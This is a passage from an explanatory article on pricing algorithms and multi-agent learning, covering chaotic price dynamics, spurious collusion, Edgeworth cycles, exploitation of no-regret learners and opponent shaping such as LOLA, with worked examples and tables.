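| 4 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 3.41 |

At 0.6, the sellers alternate between producing too little and too much, and the price swings between about 2.8 and 1.2. At 0.9, two histories whose starting outputs differ by 0.001 diverge completely within nine rounds.

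Cheung and colleagues use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos. A system is Li-Yorke chaotic if it has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart. Someone who measured output with limited precision could not tell which path the market was on, and so could not predict it.

Their theorem covers n sellers with the same cost α per unit and the same starting output. The system is Li-Yorke chaotic once the step size reaches 3(n − 1)/(n²α²). At a unit cost of 1 the threshold is 0.75 for two sellers, 0.27 for ten and 0.03 for a hundred. (With two sellers, steps of 1 or more can also drive output to zero or below, where the model stops making sense.)

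So chaos sets in at smaller steps as the market grows, but each firm's resting output shrinks at the same rate. At a unit cost of 1, the threshold for chaos is always three times the resting output, so a firm that scaled its steps to its own size would be no more prone to chaos in a large market than in a small one. Cheung and colleagues expect firms to take large steps anyway in a short-sighted pursuit of profit, and they point out that no central planner exists to enforce small ones.

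A market can also be "chaotic" in this sense and still behave regularly, because the erratic paths can be too rare to matter. At a step of 0.755, just above the threshold, two sellers that start at 0.43 settle into a regular cycle of about 0.44, 0.11 and 1.01, which buyers and sellers would find unpleasant but could predict.

Sellers might not avoid the problem by learning at different or cautious rates, though the evidence comes from congestion games, in which many drivers choose between routes, and not from work on prices. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Bielawski and colleagues that chaos arises even when groups of agents learn at different, uncoordinated rates. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) proves that chaos can persist even when learning rates adjust themselves.

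### Why price-taking sellers are stable

According to Cheung and colleagues, the chaos arises mainly because every firm tries to move the price through its own output. Each firm's adjustment would be sensible on its own, but when all firms adjust at once, they push the price up and down without control. As an alternative, they study firms that take the price as given. Under their rule, proportional response, a firm spends on producing each good what that good earned it in the last round, up to the limit of its capital.

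With one good, this process settles almost at once. Suppose two sellers each produce 0.3 units and buyers spend 1 in total, so each seller earns 0.5. Each then spends 0.5 to produce 0.5 units, so total output is 1 and the price is 1. Each seller again earns 0.5, so nothing changes after that. With many goods the process takes longer, but Cheung and colleagues prove that it still converges from any positive starting point. Each round of updates moves the firms towards the minimum of a single function they all share, and the rule limits the step size so that they cannot overshoot.

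Gradient learners ignore each other's learning, but these firms also ignore their own influence on the price. This is expensive for large sellers. In the two-seller example, the price equals cost and neither seller makes a profit, whereas each would earn 0.25 at the Nash outcome, so two large sellers would have good reason to abandon the rule. Cheung and colleagues recommend it for markets in which every firm is so small that ignoring its influence costs it little.

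### Sudden jumps from a stable price

Prices can also be stable by every standard test and still leave the Nash price from time to time. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, simulated two sellers with the same form of linear demand as the duopoly. Each seller knows how demand depends on both prices but is unsure how its rival behaves, so it keeps two models. One treats the rival's price as constant, and the other treats it as a linear response to the seller's own price (rival's price = a + s × own price). The seller charges a weighted average of the two recommended prices, plus a little random variation. After every round it updates both models, and it shifts weight to the one with the higher average profit. The sellers care only about current profit, so they have no reason to punish each other.

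Under the second model, the best price in the duopoly is (10 + a)/(2 × (2 − s)). At the Nash price the rival does not respond, so s is 0, a is 3.33 and the best price is 3.33. If the random variations in the two prices happen to coincide for a while, both sellers can come to estimate s at 0.5. Each then expects its rival to match half of any price rise, so each charges 3.89. This joint rise is much larger than the usual random variation, so it dominates the new data and pushes both estimates of s towards 1. At s = 1 the best price under the model is 5, the monopoly price. The sellers reach it almost in unison, although they observe only each other's prices and their random variations are independent.

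The mechanism resembles the omitted-variable bias described earlier, and the same formula gives the resting price, with s in place of r. Here, however, the sellers see their rival's price but mistake prices moving together for one price responding to the other.

Near the monopoly price, the sellers' prices stop moving together and vary only independently. The estimates of s drift back down, and one seller makes a large cut. The other keeps its price high for a while and then undercuts the first, and prices fall until both are back near the Nash price. To an outsider, this would look like a cartel that formed and then collapsed in a price war. Cho and Williams conclude that parallel price rises alone cannot prove collusion.

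The jumps become rarer as the sellers learn more slowly. A slow learner gives each new observation little weight, so it takes a longer run of coincidences to mislead it, and the probability of a run falls exponentially with its length. Two fair coins match ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and twenty times in a row about once in a million. If the weight on new data shrinks towards zero, as it does when a seller averages over its whole history, prices converge to the Nash level. If the weight stays fixed, which suits a seller that expects its rival to change, the jumps continue to recur.

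Smaller random price variations, on the other hand, make jumps easier to trigger, because a few coincidences then outweigh the independent variation.

When both sellers in the simulations used the response model, they earned an average of 0.680 per round, compared with 0.591 at the Nash price, which gives a profit index of about 0.36. If either used the constant model, both earned roughly the Nash profit. Sellers therefore put nearly all their weight on the response model, but only because Cho and Williams let them judge models by profit. A seller that judged models by how well they predicted the rival's price might choose differently, at least during the long calm periods when the rival does not respond.

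### Price wars without end

Some markets have no price at which every seller would want to stay. In 1925 the economist Francis Edgeworth described two sellers with limited capacity whose prices would oscillate indefinitely. Maskin and Tirole formalized a version of this idea in 1988, with two firms that take turns setting prices. The firms undercut each other in small steps until the price war becomes too costly. One of them then raises its price sharply, the other follows, and the undercutting starts again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle. Holt, Igami and Scheidegger (2021), in *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, note that the timing of the increase must be random in this theory, because if one firm always raised its price first, the other would simply wait for it to do so.

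In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), a group at IBM, found the same pattern in some of the earliest simulations of automated sellers. They modelled five sellers who had no costs and sold an identical product. A quarter of buyers checked one seller's price, a quarter compared two, and half compared all five. The most that buyers would pay was spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a monopolist would charge 0.5.

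One of the pricing rules sets the best price given the rivals' current prices. The cheapest seller reaches 65 percent of buyers, so each seller undercuts the lowest price by the smallest possible amount. At a price of 0.0196, the cheapest seller earns about 0.0125 per buyer in the market. A seller can earn as much by charging 0.5 and selling only to the 5 percent of buyers who check only its price. One seller then raises its price to 0.5, the others undercut it, and the cycle repeats.

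Kephart and colleagues compared this rule with two others. One computes the game's equilibrium, in which sellers draw their prices at random. The other uses no information about buyers or rivals and keeps moving the seller's price in the same direction until profit falls, then reverses.

| Rule used by all five sellers | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|
| Random prices from the equilibrium | 0.0129 |
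| Best reply to current prices | 0.0337 |
| Keep going until profit falls | 0.0387 |
| For comparison, a cartel charging 0.5 | 0.0500 |

The sellers that knew the least earned the most, but one best-replying seller among four of them earned 0.0690 and cut their profits to 0.0225 each. Every seller would therefore want to switch to best replies, and once all had switched, they would be stuck in the price war.

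The duopoly avoids such wars because its demand is smooth. A slightly lower price wins only slightly more customers, so undercutting a rival by a tiny amount is never the best reply. Price wars of this kind occur only when a tiny undercut wins many customers at once and some buyers will still pay a high price because they do not compare. *Price dynamics and quality in information markets* tested five pricing rules and found large cyclical price wars under most of them when buyers cared mainly about price. When buyers cared mainly about quality, every rule led to a steady equilibrium.

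*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for games with two players and two actions. Players who adapt quickly settle unless the best replies form a loop, in which case they cycle or behave chaotically.

Foresight changes price wars but does not always end them. Tesauro and Kephart (2000), in *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in agent economies*, proposed rules that predict competitors' responses, because short-sighted sellers often fell into endless wars. Kephart and colleagues also trained two Q-learners against each other. The pair usually converged when they put little weight on future profit, but with more weight their pricing rules kept fluctuating around an asymmetric solution without quite reaching it. One seller ended each price war early with a sharp cut that sent the other back to 0.5, so prices never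 fell below 0.44. The Q-learners earned 0.125 and 0.117, whereas two best-replying sellers earned 0.089 each, and buyers would have been better off with those less sophisticated programs.

### The book that cost $23 million

Prices can keep climbing even when no seller is learning. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (April 2011), the biologist Michael Eisen described two Amazon sellers that each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but when a member of Eisen's laboratory went to buy the book, the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91.

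Eisen tracked the prices and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and some hours later the second set its own at 1.270589 times that new price. Together the two rules multiplied the price by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) every day, so it doubled roughly every three days. At that rate a $100 book reaches $23 million in about 52 days. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second followed with $134.97.

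The cheaper seller presumably wanted to be just below the competition. Eisen guesses that the other seller did not own a copy and planned to buy one from its rival if an order came in, which would explain the 27 percent margin. Each rule makes sense if the rival's price is simply given by the market, but neither allows for that price being a response to its own. Neither seller learned from the weeks in which it probably sold nothing. Even a poor estimate of demand, or a simple price cap, would probably have stopped the increases long before $1 million. The case shows how fixed rules can fail when they react to each other, but it is weak evidence about learning algorithms.

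It was probably not unique. Fortune (2020) gives programs competing with one another as one of four likely explanations for bizarre online prices.

### Who loses, and how often does it happen?

Suppose one seller in the duopoly charges 1 above the Nash price and the other charges 1 below, and they swap every round. Each seller's average profit falls from 22.2 to 19.2. Buyers as a group gain 3 per round because they can buy more from whichever seller is cheaper. Buyers who cannot compare prices or choose when to buy miss most of that gain and find it harder to plan.

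Price instability harms buyers when it raises the average price. In Cho and Williams's model, for example, the jumps lift prices above the Nash level for long stretches. In the IBM price war, the five sellers earn two and a half times as much as they would in the random-price equilibrium.

Petrol stations provide the best evidence that price cycles happen in practice. Holt and colleagues used official price records from two Australian states and Germany, and had research assistants judge by eye whether each station's margins were cycling in each quarter. In the German sample, three assistants agreed on a cycle in as many as 40 percent of cases. Margins were higher with cycles in Australia but lower in Germany, so a cycle does not by itself show that drivers pay more. The results also depend heavily on the detection method, since several standard methods missed most German cycles or reversed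 the sign of the relationship between cycles and margins. Learning algorithms cannot be the original cause of these cycles, because economists were already studying them in the early 1990s.

*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) suggests that price cycles with a high average price could be evidence that the algorithms' designers colluded on their learning settings, because designers who each sought the best settings for themselves would not choose ones that produce cycles. This argument extrapolates from traffic to pricing, and designers could also share settings without colluding if they used the same software.

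There is less evidence of chaotic prices. Cheung and colleagues offer a proof and simulations, but irregular prices in real data could equally come from changing costs or demand. In simulations, most learners eventually settle. None of the sellers that Frick trained ended in a price cycle once their learning and random variation were switched off. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Excluding UCB, which again overcharged when paired with itself, 20 of 21 pairings were close to the competitive price after ten million rounds.

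Pairs of sellers that could both observe what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 rounds, or about a week if prices change every minute. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed 600,000 rounds, or more than a year. Costs, products and competitors would usually change before then, so buyers might never see the settled price that the theory predicts.

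## What happens when one seller knows its rival is a naive learner?

Suppose seller 1 in the duopoly knows that seller 2 is a naive learner. If seller 1 keeps its price fixed, seller 2 will settle at its best reply, (10 + p1)/4. Seller 1 can put that reply into its own profit formula, which becomes p1 × (12.5 − 1.75p1) and peaks at a price of 3.57.

Seller 1 then earns 22.3 per round. Seller 2, the naive learner, charges 3.39 and earns 23.0. Both earn more than the 22.2 they would get at the Nash price. The naive seller gains more because it slightly undercuts a rival that has raised its price. Buyers lose 1.9 per round, about twice the sellers' combined gain.

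Economists call a seller in this position a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, and call what it can earn the Stackelberg value. The leader has to stick to its price. Once seller 2 charges 3.39, seller 1 could cut to 3.35 and earn 22.4, but if it did this every time, the market would return to 3.33.

The naive side does worse if the same two sellers choose quantities. Seller 1 raises its output from 6 units to 6.43, knowing that its rival will respond by cutting its own to 5.89. The table shows how much each side gains or loses per round, compared with the Nash outcome of the same game.

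| What the sellers choose | Informed seller | Naive seller | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | +0.1 | +0.8 | −1.9 |
| Quantities | +0.1 | −0.8 | +2.0 |

The informed seller gains equally little in both cases. The other outcomes depend on whether the informed seller benefits from pushing its rival's price up or its rival's output down. Naive learners can lose much more outside this kind of competition. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Braverman, Mao and colleagues, in which a seller facing a buyer that learns how to bid can take almost the entire value of the trade.

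### External regret and swap regret

To work out how much an informed rival can influence a learner, theorists need a precise measure of how well the learner does, and they usually use regret. A seller's external regret is the profit it would have earned by always charging the best single price, given the prices its rival actually charged, minus the profit it did earn. Suppose seller 2 alternated between 3 and 5 while seller 1 charged 4. Seller 1 earned an average of 24 per round, but the best fixed price, 3.5, would have earned 24.5, so its external regret is 0.5 per round. A no-regret learner's external regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever its rival does.

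Swap regret is a stricter measure. It is how much the seller would have gained by replacing each price it used with another, for example charging 3.5 whenever it charged 4 and 3 whenever it charged 3.2. A no-swap-regret learner eliminates this kind of regret too.

The two measures can differ greatly in a simpler market, where two sellers without costs offer the same product, buyers will pay up to 1 and the cheaper seller serves them all. The monopoly price is 1 and the Nash price is close to zero. Imagine that both sellers always charge the same price as each other, and that this shared price X varies at random, with

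P(X ≥ x) = 1/(ex) for x between 1/e and 1

where e is about 2.718. The price is exactly 1 in 37 percent of rounds and never below 0.37. Its average is 2/e, or 0.74, so each seller earns 1/e, or 0.37. A seller that switched to a fixed price x would win the market whenever X was higher, and would earn x × 1/(ex), which is again 0.37. No fixed price does better, so neither seller has external regret. But a seller that had charged slightly less than X every time would have served all the buyers instead of half of them and earned nearly twice as much. Its swap regret is therefore about 0.37 per round.

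Both measures hold the rival's prices fixed, as a naive learner does. Wu and Zeevi point out that regret is therefore only a relative measure of success. A seller with no regret can still earn little if its rivals charge very little, and a seller with large regret can still earn well if its rivals charge a lot.

### How much can an informed rival gain?

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that an informed player can secure roughly its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by repeating one, possibly randomized, strategy. This works because the learner must eventually find its best reply to a fixed strategy.

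The informed player can sometimes do much better by changing strategy midway. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied mean-based learners, which choose actions based on average results over all past rounds. They constructed a game with a Stackelberg value of zero in which the informed player averages 1 per round by playing one action for the first half of the game and another for the second. In the second half, the learner is still responding to a mixture of the two actions, although its opponent now plays only one of them.

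In the duopoly, a seller gains little by manipulating a naive rival. If seller 2 always gives its best reply to the average of seller 1's past prices, seller 1 does best by starting with a high price and gradually lowering it to 3.35 by the end. This earns seller 1 22.4 per round instead of 22.3, while seller 2 earns more, at 23.1.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan also proved that the opponent of a no-swap-regret learner can earn no more than the Stackelberg value, apart from an amount per round that shrinks to zero. The trick therefore doesn't work against such a learner, but this doesn't keep prices low, because the Stackelberg value can itself involve high prices.

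### High prices without threats

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied the winner-takes-all market described above. One seller uses a no-regret learner, and the other chooses its pricing policy only to earn as much as it can against that learner. They proved that prices end up at a substantial fraction of the monopoly price, even if the second seller ignores everything its rival does.

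In a variation on the earlier example, only the second seller draws its price from the distribution of X, independently in every round, and the learner looks for the best reply.

| Learner's price | Learner's chance of a sale | Learner's profit | Second seller's profit | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
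| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Just under 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The learner earns the same at every price in the table, since a higher price exactly makes up for fewer sales. The second seller wants the learner to charge as much as possible, because it makes a sale only when its price is lower than the learner's. So it charges the top price slightly more often than the formula gives. This makes prices just under 1 slightly more profitable for the learner than any others, and the learner moves to them. Each seller earns 1/e and buyers pay 2/e on average, about 74 percent of the monopoly price.

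No other fixed distribution earns the second seller more. Suppose the learner's best price earns it v. The second seller can then charge x or more in at most a fraction v/x of the rounds, because otherwise the learner could earn more than v by charging just under x. Within that limit, the second seller earns at most v × ln(1/v), which is largest when v is 1/e. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the optimum for markets with up to 200 possible prices and found that each seller earns about 1/e, but they left the exact formula for discrete prices as an open question.

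Their proofs guarantee far less than this but cover many more cases. If the second seller picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the learner comes to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25, while the second seller earns 0.125. Any policy that earns the second seller at least 0.125 keeps the average price well above zero. The learner must also share in the profits. If the second seller earns c per round on average, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could then have earned at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2, so a no-regret learner must earn at least about that much.

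This result challenges the view, which Calvano and colleagues adopted from Harrington, that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to maximise profit. The second seller cannot threaten anyone, because its prices do not depend on its rival's. If the learner also has no swap regret, neither seller could gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm. Yet the second seller has large external regret. The learner charges just under 1, so the second seller could apparently earn almost 1 by charging slightly less in every round. It doesn't do so because the learner would then lower its price too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved that two mean-based learners, which do not account for this reaction, undercut each other until they earn almost nothing. A firm whose rival already uses such a learner therefore has good reason not to use one itself.

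But the learner may take a long time to reach the high price. The share of rounds in which it charges something else is at most its total regret divided by the product of the number of rounds and its margin of preference. With a margin of 0.01 and a total regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, this limit is 1, so the learner could still have charged another price in every round. With the same margin and a total regret of 1,000 after a million rounds, the limit is 0.1.

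How buyers choose also matters. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extended their proofs to smoother demand, but only for buyers who are sufficiently sensitive to price differences. In the duopoly, random prices do not help the informed seller. Its rival's best reply depends only on the average price, so varying the price lowers the informed seller's profit without changing what the rival does. Prices there rise less than a tenth of the way to the monopoly level.

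### Which guarantees keep prices low?

*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies which combinations of learners can sustain high prices in winner-takes-all markets. It assumes that sellers have equal costs and demand never increases with price.

| Sellers | Can high prices last? |
|---|---|
| Two, both without external regret | Yes, with any such demand |
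| Two, one without swap regret and one without external regret | Yes, at least when demand does not depend on price |
| Two, both without swap regret | No |
| Three or more, at least two without swap regret | No |

"No" means that each seller earns at most the profit from pricing one step above cost. A seller that often matches or exceeds its rival's price would gain by swapping that price for a lower one, and if both sellers have eliminated all such gains, only the lowest prices remain. One seller without swap regret cannot bring prices down this far alone. This is a problem for proposals to audit sellers for swap regret, because in a market with two sellers both would have to pass.

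"Yes" in the table means only that some pair of learners with these guarantees sustains high prices. Maiti and colleagues stress that typical pairs may not. They proved that two sellers without external regret can each earn at least 1/(4e²), or 3.4 percent, of a monopolist's profit. In their calculations for several common demand curves, the highest attainable share was about 1/e, which is what each seller earns when both charge the same random price X.

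High prices fall quickly as more learners join. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) proved that if M sellers have no external regret, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1) times the monopoly price, whatever the other sellers do. This limit is 74 percent of the monopoly price for two such sellers, 41 percent for three, 20 percent for four and 9 percent for five. Maiti and colleagues likewise found that the sellers' best attainable profits became negligible with more than five firms.

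Even one no-regret seller can disrupt a cartel of more sophisticated programs. Collina and colleagues started with N sellers whose strategies form an equilibrium, possibly at the monopoly price, and had one switch to a no-regret strategy. They think of this seller as a person who sets prices by hand instead of using the software. If that seller previously earned no more than the median seller, the average price falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N of the monopoly price, or 33 percent with ten sellers. This result assumes that the other programs keep the strategies they chose before the switch. If they know which seller has switched and can adapt, the price can stay high however many sellers there are.

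More learners can also make leading less profitable. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an informed player facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value.

Learning speed can also matter when sellers' costs differ. Maiti and colleagues simulated two no-swap-regret sellers, one with no costs and the other with a unit cost of 1, the most that buyers would pay. The first seller's most frequent price was about 0.8, although it might have been expected to charge close to 1 because the second could never make a profit. The most frequent price rose when the second seller learned faster and fell when the first learned faster.

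### Choosing how fast to learn

A firm that cannot steer its rival's learning directly may still influence it by choosing how fast its own program learns. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), two firms choose the learning rates of their pricing programs once, before the programs start. Each program is a naive gradient learner that adjusts its probability of charging a high price rather than a low one. The programs always end at the low price, but the firms also value the profits they earn before then.

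In the study's numerical example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If only one firm lowers its price, it earns 9 and its rival earns −3. Lowering the price therefore gains a firm 1 against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one, so each program cuts faster once the other has begun to cut. A firm with a very fast program would soon cause its rival to lower its price too, and would lose the chance to undercut it.

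Both programs start out choosing the high price with 90 percent probability, and the firms discount future profit at a rate of 1 per unit of time. If one firm's learning rate is 1, the other does best with a rate of about 0.91. When both firms choose their rates freely, the equilibrium, computed numerically, is about 0.48 each. The programs then take 2.5 units of time to reach the low price, compared with 1.2 if both rates were 1. Each firm's discounted profit is equivalent to a steady profit of 4.3, compared with 2.5 if both rates were 1.

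Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that such equilibria exist for a range of payoffs and starting points, and that more patient firms choose slower programs. These results hold only if undercutting gains less against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, and a firm loses enough when its rival joins it at the low price. If undercutting gains at least as much against a high-priced rival, faster learning is always better, so each firm wants the fastest program it can get.

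The duopoly meets only the first condition. If the sellers can charge 3.33 or 5, a seller that moves to the lower price gains 2.8 when its rival charges 5 and 5.6 when its rival charges 3.33. A low-priced seller loses 5.6 when its rival drops from 5 to 3.33, which equals the larger gain. The study's proof applies only if that loss is at least 3.7 times the larger gain, so deliberately slow learning is possible in some markets but not predicted in general. Because it is possible, final prices alone can't rule out harm to buyers along the way.

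### Simple rules against learners

Many sellers do not use a learning program. Amazon and other marketplaces offer free tools that match or undercut the lowest competing price. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues had such rules compete against a Q-learner in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues used, with ten possible prices between the Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

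| Seller facing a Q-learner | Its average price | Its profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Another Q-learner | 1.79 | 0.320 |
| Undercuts the rival's last price by one step | 1.87 | 0.361 |
| Matches the rival's last price | 1.91 | 0.337 |

In the duopoly, a seller that always charges 0.1 less than its rival's last price starts a price war with a short-sighted learner, and both prices end up at about 3.3 or just below. A learner that values future profit can discover that it does better by holding its price at 4.95. If it keeps its price at p, its rival soon charges p − 0.1, so its lasting profit is p × (9.9 − p), which is highest at that price. The learner then earns 24.5 and the undercutter 25.5.

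Wang and colleagues' Q-learner also learned to charge the monopoly price and to return to it immediately after any disturbance, because the simple rule would never raise its price first. This behaviour requires foresight, and their mathematical analysis also favours the rule when sellers give enough weight to future profit.

The researchers add that a fixed rule makes the market easier to learn because nothing in it changes on its own. The Q-learner needed about 40,000 rounds against the rule, while two Q-learners needed about 350,000. But they also made random exploration fade nearly seven times faster against the rule, which probably explains much of the difference.

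They describe the simple rules as potentially good for all sellers. That is true of price matching, where both sellers earn about 0.337. Against the undercutting rule, the Q-learner earns about 0.31, calculated from the demand formula. This is slightly less than it would earn against another Q-learner, but far more than the 0.22 it would earn at the Nash price. The rule's extra profit therefore comes partly from its rival and partly from buyers.

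To test the finding with more realistic demand, Wang and colleagues used records from a large Chinese online retailer to estimate how shoppers search and buy. They then used these estimates to simulate a market with five sellers, in which a seller that switched from Q-learning to the simple rule raised its profit by about 9 percent.

### When the learner is the victim

A seller that has stopped learning is much easier to exploit. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) trained Q-learners against copies of themselves, froze their pricing rules and then let an attacker compete with them in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*. The attacker first tries different prices to learn how its rival responds to each situation. It then computes the sequence of prices that earns it the most. With 25 possible prices, about 420 to 1,450 rounds of exploration were enough to find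 the best sequence.

In one variant, the attacker aims for high profits for both sellers. The table gives the average profits per round.

| Market | Attacker maximises its own profit: rival, attacker | Attacker raises both profits: each seller |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest seller wins all buyers | 0.000, 0.600 | 0.300 |
| The same, with demand falling as price rises | 0.000, 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Logit demand | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255 |

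In the first two markets, the attacker stayed just below its rival's price and made every sale. A no-regret learner would be better protected. Under Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' bound, it would earn at least 0.045 against an opponent that earned 0.6.

An attacker is unlikely to take all of its rival's profit for long, because a firm that suddenly earns nothing will examine its software. Rocher and colleagues found that a rival could restore its profits by retraining, and that repeated rounds of attack and retraining slowly reduced profits overall. This gives the attacker a reason to share. In all three markets, the sellers' combined profit was no higher when the attacker shared than when it kept as much as it could, so by sharing it gives up some of its own profit to keep its rival from intervening. Buyers pay more than at the competitive equilibrium in both cases.

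A seller can also profit from predatory pricing, which means using low prices to drive a rival out of the market. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) tested whether programs learn to do this in a model with three firms and four rounds. A firm that charges less than average attracts customers who stay with it in later rounds, and a firm that loses too many customers has to leave. All three firms used naive deep learning programs. Two firms had unit costs of 0.8, and the third's varied from 0.42 to 0.95 across 1,200 training runs.

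The results depended on the cost difference. When the third firm had a moderate advantage, it drove out one rival and shared the market with the other. At a cost of 0.51, for example, it began by charging barely more than its cost, one rival left by the third round, and the two remaining firms then raised their prices. With a larger advantage it drove out both rivals, and with a large disadvantage it was driven out itself. When costs were similar, nobody left. The losing firm was the less efficient one. A numerical check confirmed that the programs had come close to an equilibrium in every configuration, so the loser had little to gain from a better algorithm and did not lose because its rivals understood learning better.

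In some runs, buyers benefited from predation because the low early prices outweighed the higher prices that followed, and the exit of high-cost firms made production cheaper. The short horizon makes this result more likely, since the survivors had at most a few rounds to recover the profit they had sacrificed. If the market lasted more rounds, buyers would face the higher prices for longer, unless new sellers entered.

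## Does it help to make agents take one another into account?

In the previous section, only one seller knew that its rival was learning. Researchers in multi-agent learning have proposed giving every agent this knowledge, so that each accounts for how its behaviour affects what the others learn. They developed the idea mainly for social dilemmas, where naive learners reach outcomes that are bad for all of them. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

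### Looking one step ahead

A naive learner climbs its expected reward V1(θ1, θ2) while holding the other agent's parameters θ2 fixed. A LOLA learner climbs V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), where Δθ2 is the step it expects the other agent to take next. For a small step,

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) ≈ V1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 × (slope of V1 in θ2)

LOLA assumes that the other agent is naive, so Δθ2 = k × (slope of V2 in θ2), where k is the other agent's step size. That slope usually depends on θ1, which means that agent 1 can change the other's next step by changing its own parameters. Taking the slope of the whole expression in θ1 gives the direction in which a LOLA learner moves:

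(slope of V1 in θ1) + k × (slope of V1 in θ2) × (change in agent 2's slope per unit of θ1)

The first term is the naive update. The second is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes, multiplied by how much agent 1 can make agent 2 change. To concentrate on this influence over the other agent, Foerster and colleagues simplified the derivation by holding the slope of V1 in θ2 fixed, although it also depends on θ1.

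LOLA was tested in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. A player's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 runs, two naive learners averaged −1.98, so they defected almost all the time. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and in 81 percent of runs they played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When the learners had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, they played tit-for-tat in 66 percent of runs.

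In this game, a player scores higher with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two methods the other player uses. Against a naive learner, a LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and a naive learner averaged −1.99. Against a LOLA learner, the averages were −1.04 for a LOLA learner and −1.54 for a naive learner.

### Shaping without a model of the rival

LOLA requires the other agent's learning rule and rewards, and it looks only one step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions by treating the opponent's whole learning process as a larger game. In each move of that game, the agent doing the shaping (the shaper) chooses a strategy for a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent then updates its own strategy. Lu and colleagues trained the shaper by trial and error to maximise its total reward over 100 such moves, so it needed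 no formula for how the opponent learns. The shaper saw the opponent's current strategy in the small games, but in a more complex one it saw only the effects of past actions.

| Pairing in the prisoner's dilemma | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Model-free shaper and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Model-free shaper and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
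| Two model-free shapers | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. The shaper played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative, then alternated between defecting and a strategy close to extortion, under which the victim does best by cooperating even though the extortioner takes most of the gain. Because the naive learner adjusts gradually, it was always responding to a strategy the shaper had already dropped.

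The newest method, from Lee and colleagues, uses only what an agent sees in its own games. By the end of a series of 50 matches, a naive opponent cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and the shaper in 16.4 percent. When the shaper played its final strategy from the start, the naive opponent cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds, so the shaper must have steered its opponent by changing strategy during the series. Two copies of the shaper cooperated with each other in 99.8 percent of their final rounds.

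Agents can also learn this kind of awareness without having it built in. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that remember the whole game so far and can adapt to an opponent while playing. Each agent played half its training games against another learner and half against opponents with random fixed strategies, without knowing which kind it faced. The agents learned to cooperate, even when the researchers used a standard method that treats other agents as part of the environment. They defected if they trained only against each other, or if the researchers told them whom they were facing.

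According to Weis and colleagues, this happens because an agent that has to work out its opponent's strategy learns to adapt during the game, which leaves it open to extortion. When two agents try to extort each other, they push each other towards cooperation. If they are right, a firm could train a program naively against varied enough opponents and still get one that steers its rivals.

### Language models as shapers and as victims

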